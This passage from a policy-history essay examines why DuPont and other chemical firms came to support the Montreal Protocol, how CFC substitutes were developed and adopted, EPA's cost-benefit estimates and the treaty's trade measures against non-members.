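| 10 | 1.3% of price | 3.8% of price |

The dispute over the price ratio therefore matters. If substitutes sold for 10 times the price of CFCs, almost any profit margin would make the switch worthwhile for DuPont. If they sold for only twice the price, DuPont would need a far higher margin than it had earned on CFCs.

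Either way, the company could not make the switch alone, since its customers would buy CFCs from its competitors at a price of 1. A national ban would solve this problem only at home, but an international limit would bind foreign producers too.

A limit can also raise a producer's profits before any substitute is on sale. If governments halve the supply and the price rises from 1 to 1.20, the company earns 0.25 on each of its remaining 50 units, or 12.5. The FTC's economists had this kind of gain in mind when they urged EPA to auction its permits. According to Smith, though, DuPont held its prices down after the treaty to keep its customers for the substitutes.

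Greenpeace quotes a related explanation from Mostafa Tolba, then head of UNEP, that the industry supported the treaty because patents no longer protected CFCs and new compounds would be more profitable. The profits may well have mattered, but the expired patents cannot explain why DuPont changed course in 1986, because Smith dates their expiry to the 1940s.

### How much was at stake

Neither DuPont nor Hoechst, the largest German producer, depended on CFCs. DuPont sold about $600 million of them a year, which Falkner puts at 2% of its revenue in 1987. Hoechst sold about 200 million marks' worth, or 0.5% of its turnover. DuPont said in 1992 that giving up CFCs would have "no meaningful impact on our financial results".

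At the 3% return of the early 1980s, CFC sales of $600 million would have earned DuPont about $18 million a year after tax. By 1993 it had invested more than $500 million in alternatives, according to its annual report, quoted by Smith, or nearly 28 years of CFC profits at that rate. DuPont would hardly have spent so much just to replace those profits. It must have expected the alternatives to be a considerably better business, or have concluded that the CFC business would end whatever it did.

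The small stake also made public opinion matter more. Falkner writes that Hoechst was already moving from bulk chemicals to more profitable specialised ones when Greenpeace began to campaign against it. Its managers did not want more bad publicity for the sake of CFCs, which made up 0.5% of turnover. A company that earned most of its income from CFCs would have had much more reason to put up with the protests.

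### DuPont's rivals

European producers did not welcome the 1986 proposal. They suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes and wanted a treaty to exploit it. They reluctantly accepted a limit on world production, but only one that would let output keep growing for a while. Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended.

This is a problem for the profit explanation, because Maxwell and Briscoe also argue that the European companies had the same long-term interests as DuPont. The Europeans probably resisted because they had more to lose at first. They still depended heavily on aerosols, and experience in the United States suggested that aerosol makers would not need another CFC-like chemical. They would lose these sales early and then have to compete for the new market with DuPont, which they believed was ahead. Limits could therefore be profitable for the industry's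 leaders without appealing to every firm.

Once governments had signed the treaty, the European companies dropped their opposition and joined the race for substitutes. Their strategies differed, and Falkner shows that governments' positions often followed them:

- DuPont, Atochem and the Italian company Montedison expanded production of HCFCs while developing HFCs, which contain no chlorine and destroy almost no ozone but warm the climate. The United States and France went on to defend a long life for HCFCs.
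- ICI moved more decisively to HFCs and told the British government that an early switch was feasible. Most European governments later pressed for HCFCs to end sooner.
- Hoechst accepted an eventual phase-out of CFCs in December 1988, after a German parliamentary commission called for a 95% cut. In April 1989 it set 1995 as its target, and it actually stopped in 1994, before any other chemical company.

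DuPont had led the industry in 1986 and 1988, but by 1990 its competitor Hoechst was ready to move faster. Hoechst's decision helped the German government push the EEC towards an earlier deadline. At the London meeting that year, the EEC proposed ending CFCs by 1997, but DuPont doubted this was possible and the United States held out for 2000. The governments settled on 2000.

### Evidence against the profit explanation

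The EPA and environmental groups called for a complete phase-out within a decade, but DuPont preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years. This counts against the idea that DuPont was eager for a ban. The company could still have been protecting its profits, since a slow transition would have let it keep using plants it had already paid for while it built new ones.

Later decisions by Congress also went against DuPont. Congress taxed CFCs to capture some of the extra revenue that scarcity would bring producers. In 1990 it set limits on HCFCs, including an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used substitute then in production. DuPont had planned to meet as much as 40% of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs, and had told Congress that even the possibility of such limits would discourage investment.

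The producers also lost many customers. Electronics companies began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, or stopped cleaning them, and DuPont lost what Maxwell and Briscoe call the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. In Germany, Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt refrigerator maker to use hydrocarbons, a cheap alternative that the chemical industry did not control. By 1996 hydrocarbons were used in 90% of the country's household refrigeration market, which hurt Hoechst because it had invested in HFCs.

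Falkner concludes from this record that the industry never found a "win-win" solution. It had fought regulation for over ten years, lost a profitable niche and paid heavily to replace it. This is a good argument against the view that producers designed the treaty for their own benefit. It is a weaker argument about their motives in 1986, when DuPont could not have known about the tax or the German refrigerators. The company may have supported limits because it expected a larger profit than it eventually made.

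DuPont's research budget is better evidence of what it expected at the time. Smith reports that research on substitutes, relative to sales, stayed below half the company's average until after governments had signed the treaty. The large investments came afterwards, and Falkner puts them at over $30 million for 1988 and over $45 million for 1989. If DuPont had already had a profitable substitute and needed only a treaty to create the market, one would expect heavy spending from 1986. The European suspicion of a secret breakthrough was therefore probably wrong.

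### Profit, science or the threat of regulation

DuPont said it had followed the science. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs* (Glas), the head of its CFC division said that the company's position had evolved with the best available information. Dwight Bedsole, a DuPont manager, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. The political scientist Peter Haas also gives science a leading role, arguing in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials influenced both DuPont and the US government, which then changed the choices facing everyone else.

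The events of March 1988 fit this account well. DuPont reversed its position within days of the new findings, and McFarland had been the only industry member of the panel that produced them. Science explains less of the earlier change. In September 1986 the company still said that measurements showed no lasting change in global ozone. Its scientists' new results came from applying existing models to higher production forecasts, which others had been urging DuPont to accept for years.

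Profit explains the kind of rule DuPont wanted, but it doesn't easily explain when the company came to accept limits. In 1980, CFCs were already a poor business and DuPont knew of possible substitutes, yet it organised the campaign against EPA's proposal that year.

The threat of American regulation rose and fell at times that fit the industry's changes in position. It faded after Reagan's election and returned in 1986, when EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, believed that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. Senators introduced bills on CFCs in 1987. Haas notes that when Chafee asked the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, whether the bills had helped him get a strong treaty, Benedick said yes. More bills were pending when DuPont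 announced its phase-out.

These explanations largely fit together. Once new limits looked likely, DuPont could no longer keep its old business unchanged. It had to choose between rules for American companies alone, under which it had already lost a large part of its market, and rules that also bound ICI and Atochem. The prospect of selling substitutes made the second option even more attractive. There is little reason to think that DuPont would have asked for a limit in 1986 without the threat of regulation. The ozone hole probably did much to create that threat, even though scientists were still arguing about its cause.

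Falkner's account better explains why the treaty became stricter. Falkner argues that the companies had "technological power" because they decided which substitutes to develop and when to sell them, which shaped what governments believed was possible. Governments never seriously considered running their own research programmes. DuPont's 1986 statement that substitutes were about five years away gave EPA and environmental groups a strong argument for a phase-out. After DuPont endorsed a complete phase-out in 1988, governments could no longer easily claim that one was impossible.

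Smith points out that DuPont's claims about substitutes changed with its strategy. When it opposed limits, it said there were none. When it wanted a treaty, it said it could develop them, and when it wanted to go on selling CFCs, it said they were not ready for every use. All three claims may have been partly true, but a government that depended on the producers and had no laboratory of its own could not easily check them.

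### Alliances with companies that gain

Maxwell and Briscoe call the partnership between DuPont and environmental interests a coalition of "the green and the greedy". Environmental groups wanted fewer CFCs to protect the ozone layer, and DuPont wanted a market for CFC substitutes, so they could support the same rule for different reasons. In April 1988, for example, food-packaging companies agreed to replace CFCs with a chemical that DuPont and Allied were selling, which did 95% less damage to ozone. EPA's administrator called the pact "a model of cooperation between industry and the environmental community", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*.

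Such alliances are possible because regulation can cost some companies less than others. Those companies may support a rule partly because it hurts their competitors, whereas a rule that costs every producer the same gives none of them a reason to break with the rest of the industry. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* describes DuPont's strategy as encouraging rules that raised its rivals' costs.

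In *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, Oye and Maxwell (1994) argue from a set of environmental cases that regulation works best when it gives tangible benefits to the companies it regulates. Those companies then lobby to keep it, while the costs are spread thinly across many other people who have little reason to organise. Maxwell and Briscoe apply this argument to CFCs, whose users each paid a little more, and warn that climate policy will be harder because its costs fall heavily on particular industries.

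Spreading the costs of limits across many CFC users was not enough to prevent resistance. Users were just as scattered in 1980, and they lobbied Congress very effectively once DuPont and other producers had helped to organise them through the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. It also mattered that in 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, stopped leading the opposition and used the Alliance to win its customers over.

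DuPont's partnership with environmentalists lasted only while both sides wanted the same thing. Environmentalists had praised the company's announcement in 1988, but two years later environmental groups were urging Congress to tax DuPont's extra revenue and ban many of its HCFCs. DuPont also clashed with some customers. It planned to stop making CFCs for the American market in 1994, but 140 million cars still had air conditioners that needed them. Carmakers complained, and the US government, which had spent years trying to reduce production, asked DuPont to continue for another year.

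## How far substitutes existed before the treaty

DuPont could profit from limits on CFCs only if it had something else to sell. How close the chemical companies were to having a substitute in 1987 affects what the treaty is a precedent for. If good substitutes already existed, governments banned a product that its users could replace at little cost. If the treaty led companies to develop them, governments did something harder, and they might be able to limit other technologies before anyone knows what will replace them.

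Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, contrasts the ozone treaty with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which American leaders opposed as too damaging to the economy. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, quotes Sunstein's claim that American manufacturers "had already initiated a transition to safe CFC-alternatives" and that a treaty therefore suited them. Dugoua finds a similar view in the work of the economist Geoffrey Heal and in newspapers. This view also fits a well-known model by the economist Scott Barrett, in which each country pays for its own cuts but shares the benefits with everyone, and so is tempted to leave the cuts to others. In this model, large agreements hold only where cuts are cheap and countries would have made most of them anyway.

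Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, took the opposite view, writing that the treaty was "moving industry in directions that two years earlier had been considered impossible". Dugoua points out that Benedick supported this only with articles from the *New York Times* and a chemical trade magazine.

### Four meanings of "available"

A chemist, a toxicologist, a factory manager and a refrigerator designer would each mean something different by an "available substitute". Much of the disagreement about how far substitutes existed before the treaty comes from mixing up these meanings.

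Chemists had known the likely replacements for decades. They wanted molecules that behaved like CFCs but contained less chlorine. CFC-12, for example, has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32, which has no chlorine to destroy ozone. The hydrogen also makes HCFCs less stable, so they tend to break down in the lower atmosphere before reaching the ozone layer. Patents on HCFCs and HFCs go back to the 1930s.

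A chemical that people breathe at home or at work also has to be safe. *EPA's Safety Assessment of Substitutes for Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (US General Accounting Office, 1989) describes three rounds of testing. Laboratories look first for the immediate effects of inhaling, swallowing or touching the chemical, then for the effects of repeated exposure, and finally for cancer and other effects of lifetime exposure. They can finish the first two rounds within a year, but the last takes several. By January 1987 DuPont had ruled out HCFC-21, HCFC-31 and HCFC-133a as too toxic, and in May it reported worrying early results for HCFC-132b. HCFC-133a had caused tumours in rats, which led EPA's toxicologists to suspect several similar molecules, including HCFC-123, the leading candidate to replace CFC-11.

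Companies also had to manufacture substitutes in bulk. Of the main candidates, they already produced HCFC-22 in large quantities and HCFC-142b in small ones. Falkner reports that in 1988 observers did not expect commercial production of HFC-134a, the leading replacement for CFC-12, before 1993.

A substitute has to work in the customer's product. A new refrigerant may damage an old machine's seals or fail to mix with its lubricant, so engineers have to test each combination and sometimes redesign the equipment.

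The two best-known substitutes stood at very different points around 1987:

| Meaning of "available" | HCFC-22 | HFC-134a |
|---|---|---|
| Known in the laboratory | Yes | Yes |
| Tested for toxicity | Enough for some uses, though ICI refused to sell it for personal-care aerosols | Immediate effects only |
| Made at scale | Yes | No |
| Fitted to users' products | For some uses, with foam food packaging following in 1988 | No |

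HCFC-22 was close to ready, but it still did about 5% as much damage to ozone as CFC-12. HFC-134a did almost no damage, but it was years away from use in refrigerators or cars.

Some cuts in CFC use did not require new chemicals. In 1987 EPA assembled experts from five countries to look at the alternatives. They thought that users could recover and recycle CFCs sooner, and at a lower cost, than they could switch to new chemicals (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). Dugoua likewise describes the first large cuts as cheap and the later ones as steadily more expensive and uncertain. The 1987 treaty required a 50% cut, much of which was cheap. Sunstein's account therefore describes that first agreement fairly well, but it does much less to explain how governments could promise, three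 years later, to give up CFCs entirely.

### Research that stopped and started

Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* has the best evidence of early progress on substitutes. DuPont identified HFC-134a as a replacement for its main CFC in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. It applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives immediately before and after the treaty. Pielke thinks it "no wonder" that the company came to support regulation.

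However, DuPont did not build a factory to use the patented process in the years that followed. According to Dugoua, it and other manufacturers ended their research programmes around 1981 because they saw little sign of regulation that would make anyone pay the higher price of substitutes. Falkner reports that DuPont had spent $70 million by then, but it still had no HFC-134a to sell in 1987.

DuPont decided to revive its programme in 1986 and raised its spending sharply after the treaty. The General Accounting Office reports that one competitor, ICI, was spending about $83 million on the search for substitutes and that another, Allied-Signal, planned to spend more than $250 million over ten years. Public funding was much smaller. EPA and the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for power companies, each gave $106,000 for the first year of a university project to look for backup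 molecules. DuPont's 1988 budget of over $30 million was more than 140 times their combined contribution.

Companies stopped this research when regulation looked unlikely and resumed it when regulation looked likely. This supports Benedick's view that limits drove the search, although DuPont restarted its programme a year before the treaty, when a treaty was only a prospect. The political scientist Karen Litfin, whom Pielke quotes, compared the situation to the chicken and the egg. Companies would not develop substitutes without regulation, but many people would not support regulation without the promise of substitutes.

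### Counting patents before and after 1987

Dugoua tried to measure how much research the treaty caused. She listed 14 possible substitutes, 12 from an industry-backed study of December 1988 and 2 from histories of the treaty. She then searched American patents and Elsevier journals for every name of each molecule (HCFC-22 has 39 other names) and found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles. The annual numbers were low and nearly flat until 1987, then climbed steeply. Patents that mention HFC-134a, for instance, rose from about one a year to about 30.

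Chemical research might have been growing anyway, so Dugoua compared CFC substitutes with hazardous air pollutants, a category in American law that includes benzene and formaldehyde. Industry uses these pollutants in many of the same ways as the substitutes, but the ones she kept have no connection with ozone. Her main comparison uses the 28 pollutants whose counts had followed the trend most similar to that of the substitutes before 1987.

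Her first method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among the pollutants from the change among the substitutes:

effect = (substitutes after − substitutes before) − (pollutants after − pollutants before)

If both groups would have changed by the same amount without the treaty, the difference between their changes is the treaty's effect. By this method, each substitute gained about 21 extra patents a year from 1988 to 1992, a rise of almost 400% from the pre-treaty average of 5.4. Each also gained about 13 extra articles a year up to 1995, a rise of more than 500% from an average of just over two.

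These figures count a document once for each substitute it mentions, and about 40% of the patents mention several. Dugoua's second method, the synthetic control, treats all 14 substitutes as one molecule and counts each document once. It compares the substitutes with a weighted average of pollutants, with the weights chosen to match the substitutes as closely as possible up to 1985. After the treaty, the substitutes had 84 more patents and 49 more articles a year than this average, increases of about 135% and 180%. These estimates are much smaller than the first ones and probably more reliable, but they still mean that research more than doubled.

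Dugoua also tested the suspicion, held by some European producers in 1986, that a company was already hiding a breakthrough. Once the treaty created a market, a company with such a secret would have hurried to patent it before a competitor did, so applications should have jumped in the months after September 1987. Instead, they rose gradually. DuPont and Allied did apply within weeks for some patents that later inventors cited often, so they probably had a head start on a few technologies, but both filed most of their patents after 1989.

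Many of the inventors were also new to the field. Of the 566 companies that took out patents mentioning the substitutes after 1987, 87% had never done so before, and these newcomers took out 43% of the patents. It seems unlikely that so many companies would have started this work if a few CFC producers had already finished it.

The study is less able to separate the treaty's effect from those of other events at the time. NASA's panel released its findings and DuPont announced its phase-out in March 1988, six months after the treaty. Dugoua acknowledges that her estimates also include the effects of the 1990 and 1992 revisions and of national laws. She doubts that consumer pressure was the cause, because patents also rose sharply for almost all the substitutes that only industrial customers would have encountered. That check does not rule out that the new science alone persuaded companies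 to expect a ban.

Patent counts also record what companies thought worth protecting, but not how well an invention worked, what it cost or how soon a factory could use it. Dugoua counts any patent that mentions one of the molecules on her list. Her count may also understate research before the treaty, because the list omits candidates such as HCFC-133a and HCFC-132b. Companies had turned away from these by December 1988 because of toxicity, and any earlier research on them is not counted.

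A larger gap in Dugoua's study is that all 14 molecules are HCFCs or HFCs. Andersen and colleagues estimate that fluorinated substitutes replaced ozone-depleting chemicals in only about 15% of their uses. In the other 85%, users switched to a different kind of technology, contained the chemicals better or did without the product. The study is good evidence that limits led to research on the chemical industry's own substitutes, but learning how most users gave up CFCs requires studying the users.

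### How users gave up CFCs

**Aerosols.** Aerosol makers had substitutes that were available in all four senses. European companies had been selling CFC-free aerosols in the United States since the American ban, while telling their own governments that no alternatives existed. After the treaty, they first hoped to use HCFC-22, which required few changes to their factories. Then Johnson Wax and others began advertising "ozone friendly" sprays, and the rest of the European industry switched to hydrocarbons, as American companies had in the 1970s. Converting the factories to hydrocarbons cost more, but hydrocarbons were cheaper than HCFCs. By the end of the 1980s, most European countries were on course to cut CFCs in aerosols by 90%.

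Andersen and colleagues estimated that cosmetic and convenience sprays made up more than a third of the world's use of ozone-depleting chemicals in 1987, weighted by damage to the ozone layer. The claim that substitutes were ready is correct for these sprays, so users could make a large part of the early cuts without any new invention.

Circuit board makers had no comparable substitute. They used CFC-113 to clean off soldering residue and regarded it as essential. Chemical companies warned that it would be harder to replace than CFC-11 or CFC-12. The US military, the world's largest buyer of electronics, required suppliers to clean with CFCs.

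The first good alternative to CFC-113 for cleaning circuit boards came from outside the CFC industry. In 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a small Florida firm, Petroferm, announced that a cleaner made from natural ingredients would work. Soon after DuPont's phase-out decision, Frieherr reported in *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?* that Petroferm's chemist had switched from mainly petroleum work during the previous two years, so the project may have begun a little before the treaty. Other companies changed their soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning, an idea that came partly from Brazilian engineers at a Ford plant in São Paulo. The US military dropped its requirement. World consumption of CFC-113 fell 54%, from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992.

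In 1987, nobody could have called this solution available. According to Falkner, the change was fast because electronics companies were used to changing their processes often, had no close ties with the chemical producers, and sold products in which cleaning accounted for only a small part of the value.

**The cost to users.** The last of these points applied to many other CFC users, and a rough calculation shows how much it helped. The CFC industry estimated that American businesses used CFCs to supply $28 billion in goods and services a year. American plants made about 311,000 weighted tonnes in 1986, and Andersen and colleagues give a price of $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. At that price, the CFCs were worth roughly $400 million to $540 million, or 1.4% to 1.9% of the value of the goods and services that depended on them.

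EPA's experts expected the new chemicals to cost three to five times as much to make. If users had replaced every kilogram at three to five times the old price, their costs would have risen by about 3% to 8% of their sales. The industry had a motive to make its customers' business look large, so the true percentages may be higher. But many users found something cheaper than the new chemicals, and others used less.

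In the same industry estimate, the American equipment and other installed products that relied on CFCs were worth more than $135 billion, nearly five times the yearly sales. A business could far more easily pay more for a coolant than scrap the machine that used it.

Refrigeration and air conditioning companies were slower than other industries to give up ozone-depleting chemicals, mainly because they wanted a drop-in substitute, one that works in existing equipment with little or no change, and nobody had one ready. Their use of these chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990, while other industries were cutting theirs.

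Falkner adds a commercial reason. Refrigerator makers worked closely with the chemical companies and waited for them to supply a substitute, first HCFCs and later HFC-134a, so what the makers considered available depended partly on those companies. Engineers had already developed hydrocarbon refrigerators, but the large manufacturers had rejected them before Greenpeace's campaign in Germany. American safety rules kept hydrocarbon refrigerators out of US homes.

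Carmakers helped break the deadlock by jointly announcing that they would adopt HFC-134a as soon as they could get it. This was a risk, because regulators had not finished approving it and no company was yet selling it. Andersen and colleagues say that the announcement gave chemical companies the confidence to invest well before the treaty required it. Carmakers also worked with EPA and repair firms on machines to recover and clean the CFC-12 in old air conditioners. Sales of these machines passed $2 billion within a year. Even so, American carmakers planned to begin fitting HFC-134a systems only in 1994, seven years after the treaty and 18 years after DuPont had picked out the molecule.

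### From technical reports to tighter limits

In 1987 governments could not know how quickly any of this would happen. They had agreed to review the limits in 1990 and every four years after that. After the findings of March 1988, UNEP brought its first report forward by a year. To prepare for the review, UNEP's head, Mostafa Tolba, organised four expert panels, on atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics. UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989) combined the panels' findings for a working group that was to recommend changes to the treaty.

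The technology panel drew many of its members from the companies and armed forces that used CFCs, especially those that had already pledged to stop. These members knew from their own factories what worked, and governments could learn from them without relying on DuPont. They may also have been more optimistic than colleagues elsewhere, or have favoured the solutions their employers had chosen. Andersen and colleagues praise the panels' independence, but Stephen Andersen was one of the panels' leaders. Falkner, an outside observer, notes that members had to serve as technical experts and could only advise, while their companies kept lobbying governments as usual.

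Falkner's account shows how closely the decisions followed the panel's advice:

| What the technology panel reported | What governments then decided |
|---|---|
| 1989: users could cut the five original CFCs by over 95% by 2000 | 1990: end CFCs by 2000 |
| Before the 1990 meeting: 90–95% of solvent use could end by 2000 | 1990: add methyl chloroform, a solvent, to the treaty |
| 1991: nearly all CFC use could end between 1995 and 1997 | 1992: end CFCs by the start of 1996 |
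| 1995: ending HCFCs by 2015 was possible but would cost too much | 1995: end HCFCs by 2020, with ten more years for servicing old equipment |

As the HCFC decision shows, technical advice could also support a slower timetable.

Governments could act on this advice quickly because of a procedure called adjustment. When members vote to tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, the new limits bind all of them without ratification by their parliaments. To add new chemicals, members have used amendments, which bind only the countries that ratify them. Andersen and colleagues count six adjustments between 1990 and 2007 and five amendments between 1990 and 2016. Without adjustments, tightening the limits each time technology improved would have required another round of ratification.

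Dugoua uses this sequence to revise Barrett's model, which treats the cost of cutting pollution as fixed. Suppose governments are willing to pay up to 10 for each tonne of CFCs they give up. The first half of the tonnage costs 6 a tonne to replace and the second half costs 15, so they agree to give up only the first half. As companies make those cuts, they learn to manage without CFCs, and the cost of replacing the second half falls to 9 a tonne. Governments can now accept a complete ban they would have refused a few years earlier, even if they care no more about ozone than before.

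In reality they did come to care more. Litfin, whom Falkner also quotes on this, attributes the later revisions to both the unprecedented ozone losses that scientists were observing and the rapid progress with alternatives. The example above captures only one of these causes. It also assumes that companies believe the first limit will hold, since otherwise they have no reason to look for ways to meet it.

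Dugoua's version is consistent with both accounts of the treaty. Governments signed in 1987 because they expected the cuts to be affordable, as Barrett's model would predict. But companies still had to develop the technology, and most of them did the research after the treaty had given them a reason to.

### Substitutes that warm the climate

Governments and companies were so eager for drop-in substitutes that they paid little attention to possible drawbacks. Scientists warned as early as 1988 that HCFC-22 might prove unacceptable, but producers rushed to make more of it. Falkner writes that officials in North America and Europe largely ignored warnings that they might eventually have to regulate HCFCs and HFCs too.

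HFCs warm the climate, but so do CFCs, and far more strongly than some of the chemicals that replaced them. Andersen and colleagues rate a kilogram of CFC-12 as equal in warming effect to 10,200 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and a kilogram of HCFC-22 as equal to 1,750. Phasing out CFCs was therefore a large gain for the climate, though almost nobody had planned it. In 2007 a team led by the Dutch scientist Guus Velders, which included Andersen and DuPont's Mack McFarland, estimated the gain at about 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2010, five to six times the reduction the Kyoto Protocol aimed for in its first period. Later that year the ozone treaty's members used an adjustment to bring forward the end of HCFCs, partly because of these findings.

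When the treaty's members moved up the deadline for ending HCFCs, HFCs were an obvious replacement in cooling. The treaty did not limit HFCs because they did almost no harm to ozone. In 2009 Velders's team published estimates of how much the climate would gain from reducing them. In 2016, in Kigali, the members agreed to an amendment that phases HFCs down, the first time they had used the treaty to control chemicals for the sake of the climate alone. Some companies have since moved to hydrofluoroolefins, another family of fluorinated chemicals, and are changing their refrigerants for the second or third time since 1987. The electronics companies that learned to solder without cleaning have not needed a replacement solvent.

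## How trade bans and payments brought other countries in

Substitutes for CFCs protected the ozone layer only where people used them, and a country outside the treaty could keep making CFCs. The firms that dominated production in 1986 could not prevent this, because CFCs were fairly easy to make and nine developing countries already had plants, as Seidel and colleagues found. Sunstein quotes DuPont's warning that too narrow an agreement would lead other manufacturers to move production to "non-signatory states".

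China and India were the most important countries that had not joined by October 1989, ten months after the treaty took effect. McDonald believed they were waiting to see how much help they would get in switching to other technologies. They also complained that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for over 90% of its CFCs. Joining meant limiting a cheap refrigerant just as demand for it was growing at home.

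### What the United States stood to gain

The best-known estimate of what a country would gain from the treaty comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). EPA circulated a draft in December 1987, three months after the Montreal meeting, and published the final figures in its *Regulatory Impact Analysis* in August 1988. Sunstein takes them from a book by the economist Scott Barrett. The figures cover the period to 2075, include only costs and benefits to Americans, and are in billions of 1985 dollars.

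| Who carries out the 1987 limits | Benefits | Costs | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the treaty's members | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| The United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |

On these figures, the United States would have gained from making the treaty's cuts even if no other country had made any. Sunstein concludes that ozone was not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by leaving the effort to others, but all end up worse off when everyone does so.

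The United States still had good reason to want a treaty. EPA projected that without controls the world would lose 15.7% of its ozone by 2050. American cuts alone would reduce the loss to 10.4%, and the treaty would reduce it to 1.9%. By 2100, the projected loss was 50% without controls, 49% with American cuts alone and 1.2% with the treaty. Acting alone would only have bought time, because other countries' use of CFCs would have kept growing. (EPA capped the loss at 50% because of limits in its model, so American action might have made more difference in 2100 than these figures show.)

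### How firm the American figures were

About 96% of the treaty's estimated benefit comes from avoiding skin cancer deaths among Americans born before 2075. EPA projected 3.74 million extra deaths without controls and 90,000 with the treaty. It valued each death avoided at $3 million and raised that value by about 1.5% a year as incomes grew. It discounted future benefits by 2% a year, because economists usually treat a benefit as worth less the later it comes.

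The choice of discount rate matters a great deal because most of the deaths lie far in the future. Relative to a death avoided now, a death avoided 90 years from now has a weight of

(1.015 ÷ 1.02)⁹⁰ ≈ 0.64 at a discount rate of 2%

(1.015 ÷ 1.06)⁹⁰ ≈ 0.02 at a discount rate of 6%

EPA tested several rates, again in billions of 1985 dollars:

| Discount rate | Value of deaths avoided | Costs | Benefit per dollar of cost |
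|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43,214 | 60 | $720 |
| 1% | 10,908 | 35 | $312 |
| 2% (EPA's main case) | 3,440 | 21 | $164 |
| 6% | 54 | 5 | $11 |

The value placed on a life matters less. The benefit falls to $2,293 billion if each death avoided is valued at $2 million, and rises to $13,761 billion at $12 million.

The treaty passes all of these tests, but the argument for the United States acting alone is less secure. In EPA's main case, American cuts alone would have produced 38% of the treaty's benefit from avoided deaths. If that share also held at a 6% discount rate, acting alone would have produced roughly $21 billion in benefits for $5 billion in costs. That is still a good return, but a large enough error in the forecast of deaths would have eliminated it.

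Such an error was quite possible. Sunstein also gives a rough global estimate, based on a 1997 Canadian study, that the treaty would prevent 333,500 skin cancer deaths worldwide by 2060. That is less than a tenth of EPA's figure for Americans alone. Much of the gap is probably due to the periods covered, because EPA counted deaths over the lifetimes of people born as late as 2074 and expected the worst ozone loss late in the century. Even with far fewer deaths prevented, the global estimate puts the benefits at about $1.1 trillion and the costs at $235 billion.

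Such totals may not explain what governments do. EPA published its figures too late to influence the signing, but Sunstein reports that an earlier study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers, which also found that the benefits far exceeded the costs, helped to settle a dispute within the Reagan administration. A law blog post, *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, objects that nationwide totals are a poor guide to political action. The history of CFC regulation gives this objection some support, since organised CFC users helped to defeat EPA's proposal in 1980 although the public stood to gain from limits then too. Daniel Magraw, replying to Sunstein, also doubts that cost-benefit analysis is a reliable method.

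### Why other countries were harder to persuade

Other governments had less reason to act alone. In 1987, European countries wanted only a freeze. Sunstein argues that for developing countries, the benefits at home did not seem to justify the cuts. The skin cancer risk falls mainly on light-skinned people, so many of these countries could expect a smaller health benefit than the United States.

EPA also estimated that if almost no developing countries took part, extra American deaths under the treaty would rise from 90,000 to about 150,000, and the value of deaths avoided would fall by $60 billion. That is only 2% of the total but nearly three times what EPA expected the treaty to cost the United States. EPA may have underestimated the harm, because it assumed that CFC use outside the treaty would grow more slowly as industry everywhere adopted new technology. If manufacturers had moved their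 CFC plants to non-members instead, the damage would have been greater.

### The trade rules

The 1987 treaty gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade with those that did not. McDonald sets out four measures, which were to take effect in stages:

1. **Imports of the chemicals.** From 1 January 1990, members could not buy CFCs or halons from non-members. A new CFC plant outside the treaty would therefore have no customers inside it.
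2. **Exports of the chemicals.** McDonald lists a ban on exports to non-members from 1 January 1993. This is the measure most like today's controls on exports of AI chips, since it denies outsiders a supply they may not be able to replace.
3. **Products containing them.** By the start of 1992, members were to draw up a list of such products, which McDonald expected to include refrigerators, air conditioners and foam plastics. A year after adopting the list, they would ban imports of these products from non-members.
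4. **Products made with them.** By the start of 1994, members were to decide whether they could also ban goods such as televisions and computers, whose makers had used CFCs to clean the parts. This was only a threat, and a hard one to carry out, because a solvent that has evaporated leaves customs officers little to test for.

An accounting rule reinforced the limits on exports. From 1993, a member could no longer subtract exports to non-members when it calculated its consumption (Ogden 1988, *The Montreal Protocol*). The imaginary country from earlier could make 70,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs only if it exported 15,000 of them. If its only foreign customers were outside the treaty, it would have to cut production to 55,000.

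Members were also supposed to avoid giving non-members technology, loans or subsidies to build CFC plants, though they could still share methods of recycling CFCs. A non-member could escape the trade restrictions without joining the treaty if it followed the main limits and reported its data.

An earlier treaty had used trade in this way. *Rethinking Climate Change Governance*, a presentation from the French development research foundation FERDI, gives the example of the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911, which banned imports of seal skins without proof of origin to discourage newcomers from hunting. The presentation describes the Montreal measures as meant to deter countries from staying out of the protocol.

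### How joining could become the better choice

Barrett's earlier model, which predicts that large treaties hold only where they require little, leaves out trade bans. Dugoua reports that Barrett later argued that the trade measures solved the Montreal Protocol's enforcement problem. Without these measures, a country outside the treaty keeps its cheap CFCs and still benefits from the ozone that others protect. The measures make it lose markets and suppliers, and the loss grows with each country that joins, until staying out costs more than joining.

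An invented game shows where that point might lie. Ten identical countries decide whether to join. Joining costs a country 5, and each country that joins provides a benefit of 1 to all ten, including itself. Suppose *k* of the other nine have joined. The tenth country then gets

joining: (*k* + 1) − 5 = *k* − 4

staying out: *k*

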